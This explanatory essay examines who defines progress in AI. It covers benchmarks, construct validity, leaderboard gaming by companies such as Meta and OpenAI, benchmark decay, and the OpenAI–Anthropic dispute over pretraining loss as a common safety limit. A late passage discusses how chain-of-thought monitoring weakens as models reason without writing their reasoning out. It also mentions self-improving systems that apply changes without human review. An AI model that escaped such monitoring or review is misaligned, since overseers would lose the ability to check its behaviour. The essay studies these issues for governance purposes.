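# Who Decides What Counts as Progress in AI, and How That Power Can Be Made Accountable

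## What it means to define progress in AI

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems get better over time. Researchers, companies and governments usually describe it with numbers, such as how many more problems a new model solves on a programming test than the last one did, or how many fewer false answers it gives. Each number depends on people's choices about which test to use, how large a gain matters, and which changes to the system to keep. For the most capable systems, many of these choices are made by the companies that train them, known as frontier developers.

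### How developers build a frontier model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text and computer code. Billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how such a network responds. Developers set these numbers through a training process rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes that process in stages.

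Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of that data, over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on selected examples of the work it should do. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high grades. The grades may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They then add filters, tools and a user interface, release the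 product, and keep updating it.

At each of these stages, somebody has to judge whether a change made the model better. Most frontier companies publish little about how they judge this, so open projects give the clearest view. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six language models along with their data, code and training logs. Pretraining uses most of the computing budget, so the team settled the main questions about it beforehand with small experiments, including how to mix the training text. They considered a mix heavy in web pages, one heavy in mathematics, and one heavy in the instruction-style material that developers normally save for fine-tuning.

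The team trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on each mix and averaged its scores over 13 tests. The instruction-heavy mix scored highest, at 40.5, and the web-heavy mix lowest, at 36.6. The team also fitted curves to 33 small training runs per mix and used them to estimate the scores of much larger models trained on 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The estimates reversed the order, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one at about 31 billion parameters. The team followed the estimates, even though they extrapolated to about 340 times the largest amount of text in the fitted runs and the team had no large run of any of the three mixes to check them against.

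Averaging across the 13 tests also affected the choice. The maths-heavy mix had the highest predicted scores on the two tests of competition mathematics, so a team that cared mainly about that subject would have had a reason to choose it instead.

### Metrics, benchmarks, thresholds and retention decisions

A metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a number, so that people can compare systems or versions of one system. One example is the share of programming problems a model solves. Another is pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text, which is a candidate for a single measure of progress.

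A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research service, adds to this definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as a shared framework for comparing models. Developers also build private or special-purpose benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes a collection of benchmarks that the open model's developers assembled to guide their own decisions during base-model training, using small models to save computing power.

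A threshold is a value or a described ability that triggers a stated consequence. In ordinary engineering, a team might adopt a change only if it adds two points to the score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, which call for stronger safety, security or governance measures when a model reaches a certain dangerous capability.

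A retention decision is a choice between keeping a candidate change, so that later versions build on it, and discarding it. People don't have to make every such decision themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, software generates the verdict while people audit the outcomes. In the third, the system produces, checks and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the surveyed work falls under the second. Even when software generates the verdict, it applies a definition of "better" that someone or something had to supply.

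These definitions identify three powers: choosing the measure, setting the threshold for success, and deciding whether to keep the change. One company can hold all three, but they can also be divided among different groups. An invented example shows how much someone can do with only one of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer considers two changes to a model. Change A raises its score on a coding test by 4 points and lowers its score on a test of factual accuracy by 2. Change B raises the coding score by 1 point and the accuracy score by 2. The developer gives each test a weight and combines each change's two results into one number.

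| Weights (coding / factual accuracy) | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = **2.2** | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = **1.3** |
| 30 / 70 | 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = **−0.2** | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = **1.7** |

If coding gets 70 percent of the weight, A is the larger improvement. If it gets 30 percent, A makes the model slightly worse and B improves it. If *w* is the weight on coding, A scores 6*w* − 2 and B scores 2 − *w*. The two are equal at *w* = 4/7, or about 57 percent, and A scores higher when the weight on coding is above that.

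If the developer keeps only changes that score at least +2.0, A passes and B fails under the 70/30 weighting, and neither passes under the 30/70 weighting. Unlike A, B improves the model on both tests, but it fails at every weighting that gives coding any weight. If the minimum were +1.0, B would pass under both weightings.

Deciding whether to keep A is a further step, and a score of 2.2 does not oblige anyone to keep it. A manager could require that no tested ability get worse, which would rule out A whatever the weights. Checks for such losses are common. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which presents an open recipe for an intermediate training stage, tracked general benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense to catch them.

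Through all of this the facts about the systems never change. A always adds four coding points and costs two factual ones.

If the developer reports the two results separately instead of combining them into one number, outsiders can apply their own weights. But the developer must still decide whether to include change A in the next version of the model. If it does, it is treating four points of coding as worth at least two points of factual accuracy, whether or not anyone writes the weights down.

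### Who holds each power

| | Choosing the measure | Setting the bar | Keeping or discarding the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Yes: internal tests, and which public benchmarks to report | Yes: release standards and their own safety thresholds | Yes |
| Benchmark makers | Yes: tasks, scoring, and when to retire a test | Rarely | No |
| Independent evaluators | In part: their own tests, within the access they have | Rarely, though they may judge whether a model has crossed a bar | No |
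| Governments | In part: laws that rely on benchmarks, and public testing | In part: legal definitions of serious harm | No direct say over changes during training |

*Harder Than the Task* (2026) lists 522 prominent benchmarks, drawn from public indices, the research community and frontier developers' reports on their own models. But *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) describes a persistent concentration of benchmark influence in certain institutions, which makes results easier to compare but can leave out problems that matter in other languages and cultures. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that the organisations that maintain test suites also decide how to weight the abilities tested and when to replace the suites. It argues that most of these organisations have some tie of employment, funding or access to the systems they evaluate.

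Companies have mostly set their own capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an independent evaluator, which found such thresholds in 9 of 12 published company safety policies. They describe the thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified, and note that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one. Lawmakers have begun to set requirements too. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

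In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) foresaw the gap in governments' ability to measure AI and urged them to build their own capacity. They predicted that the private sector would otherwise fund measurement schemes that fit narrow commercial interests. Clark worked at Anthropic, which develops AI itself.

The last column of the table is the most lopsided. Outsiders can publish a benchmark or pass a law, but only the developer decides whether to keep or drop a change inside a training project. The developer is accountable for that decision if someone can make it explain and justify the decision and face consequences for it.

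### Why "better" includes a value judgment

Calling a change an improvement makes two claims, which the philosopher Dellsén separates in *Scientific Progress*: a descriptive claim that the thing has changed, and a normative claim that its new state is better, in the relevant respect, than the old one. Tests can establish that change A trades two factual points for four coding points, but no further test of A will show that the trade is worth making. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), progress in science has the same structure, because one stage is better than another only relative to some standards or criteria. The entry also discusses Isaac Levi's argument that inquiry has several aims, some of them in conflict, so its goal has to be a weighted combination. The 70/30 and 30/70 weightings are two such combinations.

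Defining progress involves value judgments even when only one ability is being measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gap between a cheap model and an expensive one shrinks toward zero as both approach that limit. Task length has no limit, so the expensive model can stay ahead indefinitely. The engineers could therefore watch the same models for years and disagree about whether the expensive one is still worth the extra money.

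A change of scale can have the same effect. If a model's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, its accuracy rises by 9 percentage points and then by only 0.9, yet each step removes nine in ten of the remaining errors. Progress seems to stall for someone reading the accuracy figure, but not for someone who has to deal with the errors.

Darrell Rowbottom, whose book Dellsén is answering, argues that science as such has no aim, so no aim can supply an objective standard of progress. On his view, claims of scientific progress are true only relative to standards that individuals or groups impose. Dellsén largely accepts the premise about aims but denies that the conclusion follows, because a thing can improve without getting closer to any aim of its own. Sharpening improves a knife, for example, though a knife has no aims. If someone hides the cigarettes of a friend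 who is trying to ruin their own health, the friend gets healthier, which is a real improvement even though it goes against the friend's aim. By the same reasoning, a developer's goals do not determine whether its model has become better.

Rowbottom also argues that objective standards of progress would be strange things whose origin nobody can explain and which nobody could come to know. Dellsén replies that this difficulty affects every value judgment equally. The reply removes any special reason to be sceptical about progress while remaining confident about, say, health or fairness, though it does not prove that objective standards exist.

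Much of this dispute can stay open for practical purposes. Once people have agreed on what they want from a system, whether a given measure tracks it is a factual question, and some measures track it badly. A test may not capture the ability its name suggests, a problem researchers discuss as construct validity. Its scores may also vary too much to be useful. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 saved versions of a model of about a billion parameters from one training run, and its score on a science-question benchmark varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points. Change B's single point on coding could be only this kind of variation.

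They also checked how often a benchmark ranks small models in the same order as larger models trained on the same data, which developers need to know before an expensive run. The best predictor of this agreement was the ratio of signal (how far apart different models score) to noise (how much one model's score varies late in training). Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of correct orderings. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, several convenient early measures improved during training but did not track the final results closely enough to guide decisions, so the team also ran the later training stages to judge its recipes.

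Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first, then running code against tests, then AI models acting as judges, and last a model's confidence in its own answers. But the ranking applies only after a developer has chosen what to improve. A developer could use the most reliable feedback available to keep improving a skill that was no longer worth the effort, and the feedback would not show this.

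## Metrics: who chooses what is measured

Before a developer can build toward a test, someone has to choose the test. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that people who define a benchmark, and can get others to adopt it, gain control over what researchers work on and which results count as success. On this view, control of benchmarks is control over the direction of AI. The argument rests on three premises:

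1. Developers improve their systems at whatever the benchmarks measure.
2. Facts about the systems do not settle what to measure, so somebody has to choose.
3. Only a few parties make that choice, and many of them have a stake in the results.

### Do developers build toward benchmarks?

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 people in the United States who work in research, products or policy and have used benchmarks or decided against them. The researchers among them described strong pressure to raise scores. One, who leads an AI team, said a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. A doctoral student said a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem, so releasing a benchmark can be enough to make a subfield grow.

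An experiment with data from Chatbot Arena shows how far developers can raise a score by training for it. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by the votes of users, who type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, with different shares of it taken from the Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style requests, while the version trained on 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. The extra Arena data did little to improve results on other tasks. Researchers often cite this kind of outcome as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

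Some people who work on products told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarks were too far removed from their customers' work, so they built their own or checked outputs by hand. Another, a software developer, had never seen anyone launch a product, or call off a launch, because of a benchmark. If benchmarks rarely decide what companies release, controlling them may not give anyone much control over AI.

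However, the interviewees also said a bad score could stop a model even where a good score couldn't get it released. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A company that replaces a public benchmark with a private one is still building toward a measure, but one it chose itself. So the objection mostly describes a shift of power from benchmark publishers to the companies that build the models. With only 19 interviewees, the study can't establish how common either practice is.

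### Construct validity

Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "safety" directly, so benchmark makers pick tasks to stand in for them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits such as personality.

GSM8K, for example, is a popular benchmark meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its makers chose school word problems as the task and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the right one. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the model may have seen similar ones in training.

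*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how carefully benchmark makers handle this step. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts checked the remaining articles by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered a fixed set of questions about how each benchmark's makers defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims.

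| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Makers defined what they were measuring | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| The definition was contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Makers gave evidence or reasons that the test was valid | 53.4% of benchmarks |
| Makers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of benchmarks |
| The test used complete real-world tasks | under 10% of benchmarks |

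These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, which have become important.

Facts alone do not settle what to measure, and contested definitions show this most clearly. "Harmlessness" has many possible meanings, and no experiment on a model can show which is right. Even when a term's meaning is clear, someone has to decide how much of that quality is desirable. Safety researchers test whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at accepting harmless ones.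 A developer that tracks only harmful requests is therefore likely to end up with a more cautious model than one that tracks only harmless requests.

### Does the choice of test change the result?

The same study contains the best evidence against this premise. Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by the ability each was supposed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. Rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test often agreed about as closely as rankings on two reasoning tests. A statistical model that gave each AI system a single ability also predicted its answers to individual questions on both kinds of test almost as well as a model that gave it two. If the system that leads on one test usually leads on the others, who picks the test may hardly matter.

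But the developers of these finished models had trained them for many abilities at once. A developer that aimed at only one could get a very different result, as the Arena experiment shows. Desai and colleagues add that their method does not separate out a general ability that may raise scores on many tests together.

Benchmarks also agreed much less on safety. Two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusal, often ranked the models differently. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may have several largely unrelated parts. Still, the disagreement means a developer can look better or worse on "bias" depending on which test it reports.

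Desai and colleagues studied tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, some of which use another AI model to grade free-form answers. For pairs of tests, whether both used an AI grader was a better predictor of how closely their rankings agreed than whether both were meant to measure the same ability. A benchmark maker's seemingly technical choice of grading method may therefore affect which models rank highest.

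A benchmark's label can mislead people about what a developer has improved. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. A company could therefore improve its model's reasoning, report a higher BBQ score, and appear to have reduced bias.

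### Who makes the tests, and who picks them?

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied which results developers choose to advertise. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2 percent) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5 percent) appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular benchmark, based on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8 percent of the announcements.

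A few parties can still be in charge even though anyone can publish a benchmark and none of the hundreds that exist dominates. Customers and journalists mostly see the results that a company decides to show them. A wider choice of benchmarks gives the company more freedom to pick flattering results and makes rival models harder to compare.

Developers disagree about what the same benchmark tests. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but developers presented it that way in only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent. xAI listed it under "Coding" for one model and "Cost-efficient Intelligence" for another.

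Companies also write many of the tests. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9 percent of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0 percent in academia. Among benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share was 49.3 percent. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI accounted for 10 of these.

Outside criticism seems to have had little effect on which benchmarks developers advertise. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly conflicted with the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. More than 60 percent of that year's mentions of the benchmark in model announcements came after the report.

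None of the 231 benchmarks tested for social bias or other safety problems. This is partly because the researchers left out model cards, the separate technical documents where companies usually put safety results. The study covers what companies tell the public, so it provides little evidence of what they measure internally.

The third premise therefore needs a small correction. Many people write benchmarks, but a few companies decide which results the public hears about. Two cases show how they have used that power.

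### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI hired expert mathematicians to write them as a test for a new generation of reasoning models. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and presented the model's FrontierMath result as one sign of a breakthrough.

OpenAI paid to create the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3 came out, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the problems. By January 19, 2025, Epoch AI was facing public criticism for waiting to disclose the funding.

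Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation, but their evidence supports a narrower criticism. They do not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a benchmark that relies on expert mathematicians needs funding. But people who had relied on FrontierMath as an independent test did not know that one of the companies it would rank had paid for it. Once they found out, their only assurance about the training data was an unwritten promise.

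### Meta, Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Meta's case concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that the company did not own or create. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected random contests from the Arena and traced the unnamed models to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks was included.

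The Arena's organisers allowed some companies to test many model variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers found no academic lab doing this and concluded that only certain developers knew it was allowed.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. An Arena score depends partly on luck, such as which requests and which voters a model happens to get. If *N* variants receive the measured scores *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the expected value of the highest score is greater than the expected value of any one of them:

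E[max(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)] > E[*b*ₖ]

Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10, with independent, normally distributed errors). The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average, an advantage that a company submitting only one model doesn't get.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was within the scores' margins of error, so luck alone can explain it, and a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. The team then submitted two different candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

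The researchers also estimated the advantage by simulation, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

Private testing also gives developers data, because each contest provides another user request that they may be able to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with publicly available weights received a combined 29.7 percent. Since training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate on Arena-style requests, the companies with the most models on the site had the best chance to improve their scores there.

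Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they became suspicious when the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They asked the organisers about it in November 2024. In December the organisers published a policy that promised to show all models at a consistent rate, but the researchers kept seeing differences. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting people try models still in development. They proposed that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

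Branford and Kraft quote an interview published in January 2026 in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no model that a customer could download had all the advertised scores.

### Why benchmarks wear out

A benchmark loses value over time even if nobody tries to game it. One cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from a programming contest site. The model regularly solved easy problems published before September 5, 2021, but none published later, probably because it had memorised the older answers. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found that only nine of 30 models came with a report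 on how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

A benchmark can similarly become less useful without any leak. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers keep the techniques that raise scores on one popular benchmark, the field's methods slowly adapt to it.

The other main cause is saturation, when the leading models all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tasks, saturated early. Models passed human performance on it within 18 months.

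Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang combine these effects in a mathematical model in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They treat a system's score *s* as a signal of its true quality *q*:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

The term *ξ* (xi) is bias, a predictable gap between score and quality. It may come, for example, from contamination or from tuning a system to the test. The term *ε* is random noise, and *B* is the benchmark's validity, which in this model means its ability to separate the best current systems. The noise in the score has variance *σ*²/*B*², where *σ*² is the variance of *ε*, so halving *B* quadruples that variance.

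Validity depends on the individual test items:

*B* = Σ *ω*ⱼ · *φ*(*θ*ⱼ − *c*) · (1 − *z*ⱼ)

Here *ω*ⱼ is the weight of item *j*, *θ*ⱼ is its difficulty, and *c* is the ability of the best current systems. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty equals ability and falls as the gap between them grows in either direction, because an item that every system solves or every system fails can't help rank them. The last factor, *z*ⱼ, ranges from 0 to 1 and represents how much developers or their models have already seen the item or adapted to it.

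A hypothetical benchmark shows how quickly a fixed test can decay. It has ten equally weighted, unleaked items at each difficulty level from 1 to 5. An item counts fully if it matches the best systems' level, half if it is one level away, and not at all otherwise. When the best systems are at level 3, *B* is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. When they reach level 6, only the ten level-5 items still count, at half value each, so *B* falls to 5 and the variance of the noise is 16 times as large. If leaks then halve the value of those items, the variance is 64 times as large as it was at level 3.

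The obvious remedy is to write harder items. Under the model's assumptions, each step up in difficulty adds more to their cost than the last, because fewer experts can write and check them, so a benchmark becomes more expensive to maintain as AI improves.

Private organisations will also spend too little on that work, according to the model, because most of the benefit goes to others. Regulators, customers and rival labs can all use a good benchmark without paying for it. If its producer captures a quarter of the value it creates, the producer will stop investing when another dollar would still bring society four dollars of benefit.

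As a test's score becomes more important, a company that can give more weight to items that suit its own systems gains more from doing so, and has a stronger reason to spend money on influencing the test. Esposito and Zhang think the more common method is to influence which abilities the test includes and when its maker retires old items. In the equation for *s*, raising *B* reduces noise but does not remove the bias *ξ*. A benchmark with plenty of fresh, difficult items could therefore give precise scores that still favoured one company.

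As evidence that the necessary experts are scarce, the two researchers use data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a commercial platform that supplies skilled workers for AI training and evaluation. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, people doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than people doing the easiest quarter. This is consistent with scarcity, but micro1 sells the kind of labour that the paper describes as scarce and undervalued, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The data also cover pay for many sorts of task and do not track what benchmark items cost as AI improves. That cost might not rise if AI systems learned to write and check difficult items reliably.

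Test makers can slow the decay by keeping current items secret, although outsiders then need some other way to check the test.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of these criticisms. Hardt agrees that benchmarks encourage gaming and narrow research, and is especially convinced that they give large technology companies a structural advantage. Yet competition on benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances, so anyone who accepts that AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked.

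Hardt's main example is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that was central to the rise of deep learning in the 2010s. It supported real improvements for nearly a decade, even though people put benchmarks on the internet and used the same test data repeatedly. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test data away, and this reuse should have made the results worthless.

Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores do not. CIFAR-10 contains tiny, blurry pictures in only ten categories, but popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet. To test the idea harder, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but differed from it as much as possible in everything else. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. Their accuracy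 changed, but the designs ranked in the same order.

This is a strong reply to worries about construct validity. A test can measure a model's ability poorly and still rank two models correctly, which is all a developer needs when choosing between designs. This also limits what a biased test maker could achieve, at least among tests of the same general kind.

It is a weaker reply to the argument about direction. Even if image classifiers ranked the same on every dataset, that wouldn't show that image classification deserved a decade of effort. Hardt recalls companies competing fiercely to build the best classifier of dog breeds, which mattered because ImageNet included dog breeds. The history used to show that benchmarks produce progress also shows how strongly they can direct people's work.

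Hardt also doubts that rankings will remain as stable for language models. Developers now train on huge collections of web text, so one model may have had more practice for a given test than another. Researchers can correct for this by training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Good graders are harder to find once models know more than the people checking them. Developers can use AI models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. When the judge is no better than the model it is grading, even the best statistical corrections help no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

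The last difficulty is combining many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task is a vote, and no voting rule is free of flaws. If model A beats model B on three of five tasks and the benchmark ranks models by their average place, A leads with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Suppose a model C is then added that loses to B on every task but beats A on the two tasks A lost to B. A drops to third place on those two tasks, so its average becomes 1.8, while B's stays at 1.6. B now leads the ranking, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed.

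## One number for progress: the dispute over pretraining loss

A measure that didn't depend on a list of tasks would avoid the problem of combining them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as such a measure. Developers would use it to compare their models and agree on safety standards. Twelve days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Both published loss figures of a kind that companies rarely share, so outsiders can check parts of each argument.

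### How loss and perplexity work

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes the loss as the model's average surprisal, where surprisal is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. For a text of *T* tokens:

surprisal of token *t* = −log *p*(*x*ₜ | all earlier tokens)

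loss = (1/*T*) × the sum of all *T* surprisals

perplexity = 2^loss with base-2 logarithms, or *e*^loss with natural logarithms

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With base-2 logarithms, the surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The loss is their average, 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2² = 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The surprisals add up to 6 bits, which is also the least space needed to store those tokens for someone who has the same model, so researchers treat good prediction and good compression as the same thing.

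Pachocki gave OpenAI's results as log-perplexity, another name for loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the values in the first column below. Converting them to perplexity depends on the base of the logarithm, and machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity if natural logs | Perplexity if base 2 |
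|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | below 1.74 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.69 |

A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.80 cuts perplexity by 17 percent if the loss uses natural logarithms and by 12 percent if it uses base 2. A reader could not infer from either figure that the later models can do research mathematics. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an older forum discussion, makes the same complaint about an earlier text-prediction test, where it was not obvious why a score of 0.80 was useful and a score of 0.90 largely useless.

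Loss also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total surprisal of 250. If one model's tokenizer (the software that splits the text) produces 250 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other's produces 200 longer tokens, its loss per token is 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change.

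### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from a single, simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, better compression improves the intelligence those techniques rely on, and a company that tracks compression doesn't have to guess which tasks will matter next.

OpenAI released the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same set of text, which came from its own codebase and was held out of training. In an analysis for the evaluator METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

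As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the limit were 0.70, a company at 0.76 would have less than five months to improve its monitoring at the recent rate of progress, but about two years and nine months at the earlier rate.

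Pachocki's September essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), helps explain why loss might matter for monitoring. OpenAI has mainly monitored models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Overfeed.news reports from the November post that writing out reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Together, these points suggest that loss tracks roughly the kind of ability that is hardest to monitor through chain of thought. A limit on loss would then have a safety purpose even if loss were a poor guide to a finished model's overall abilities.

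### Kaplan's three objections

The first drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists the models Kaplan used as evidence, with their losses and scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability. The last column below adds scores, with 90 percent intervals, from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public index on which Anthropic based AECI.

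| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
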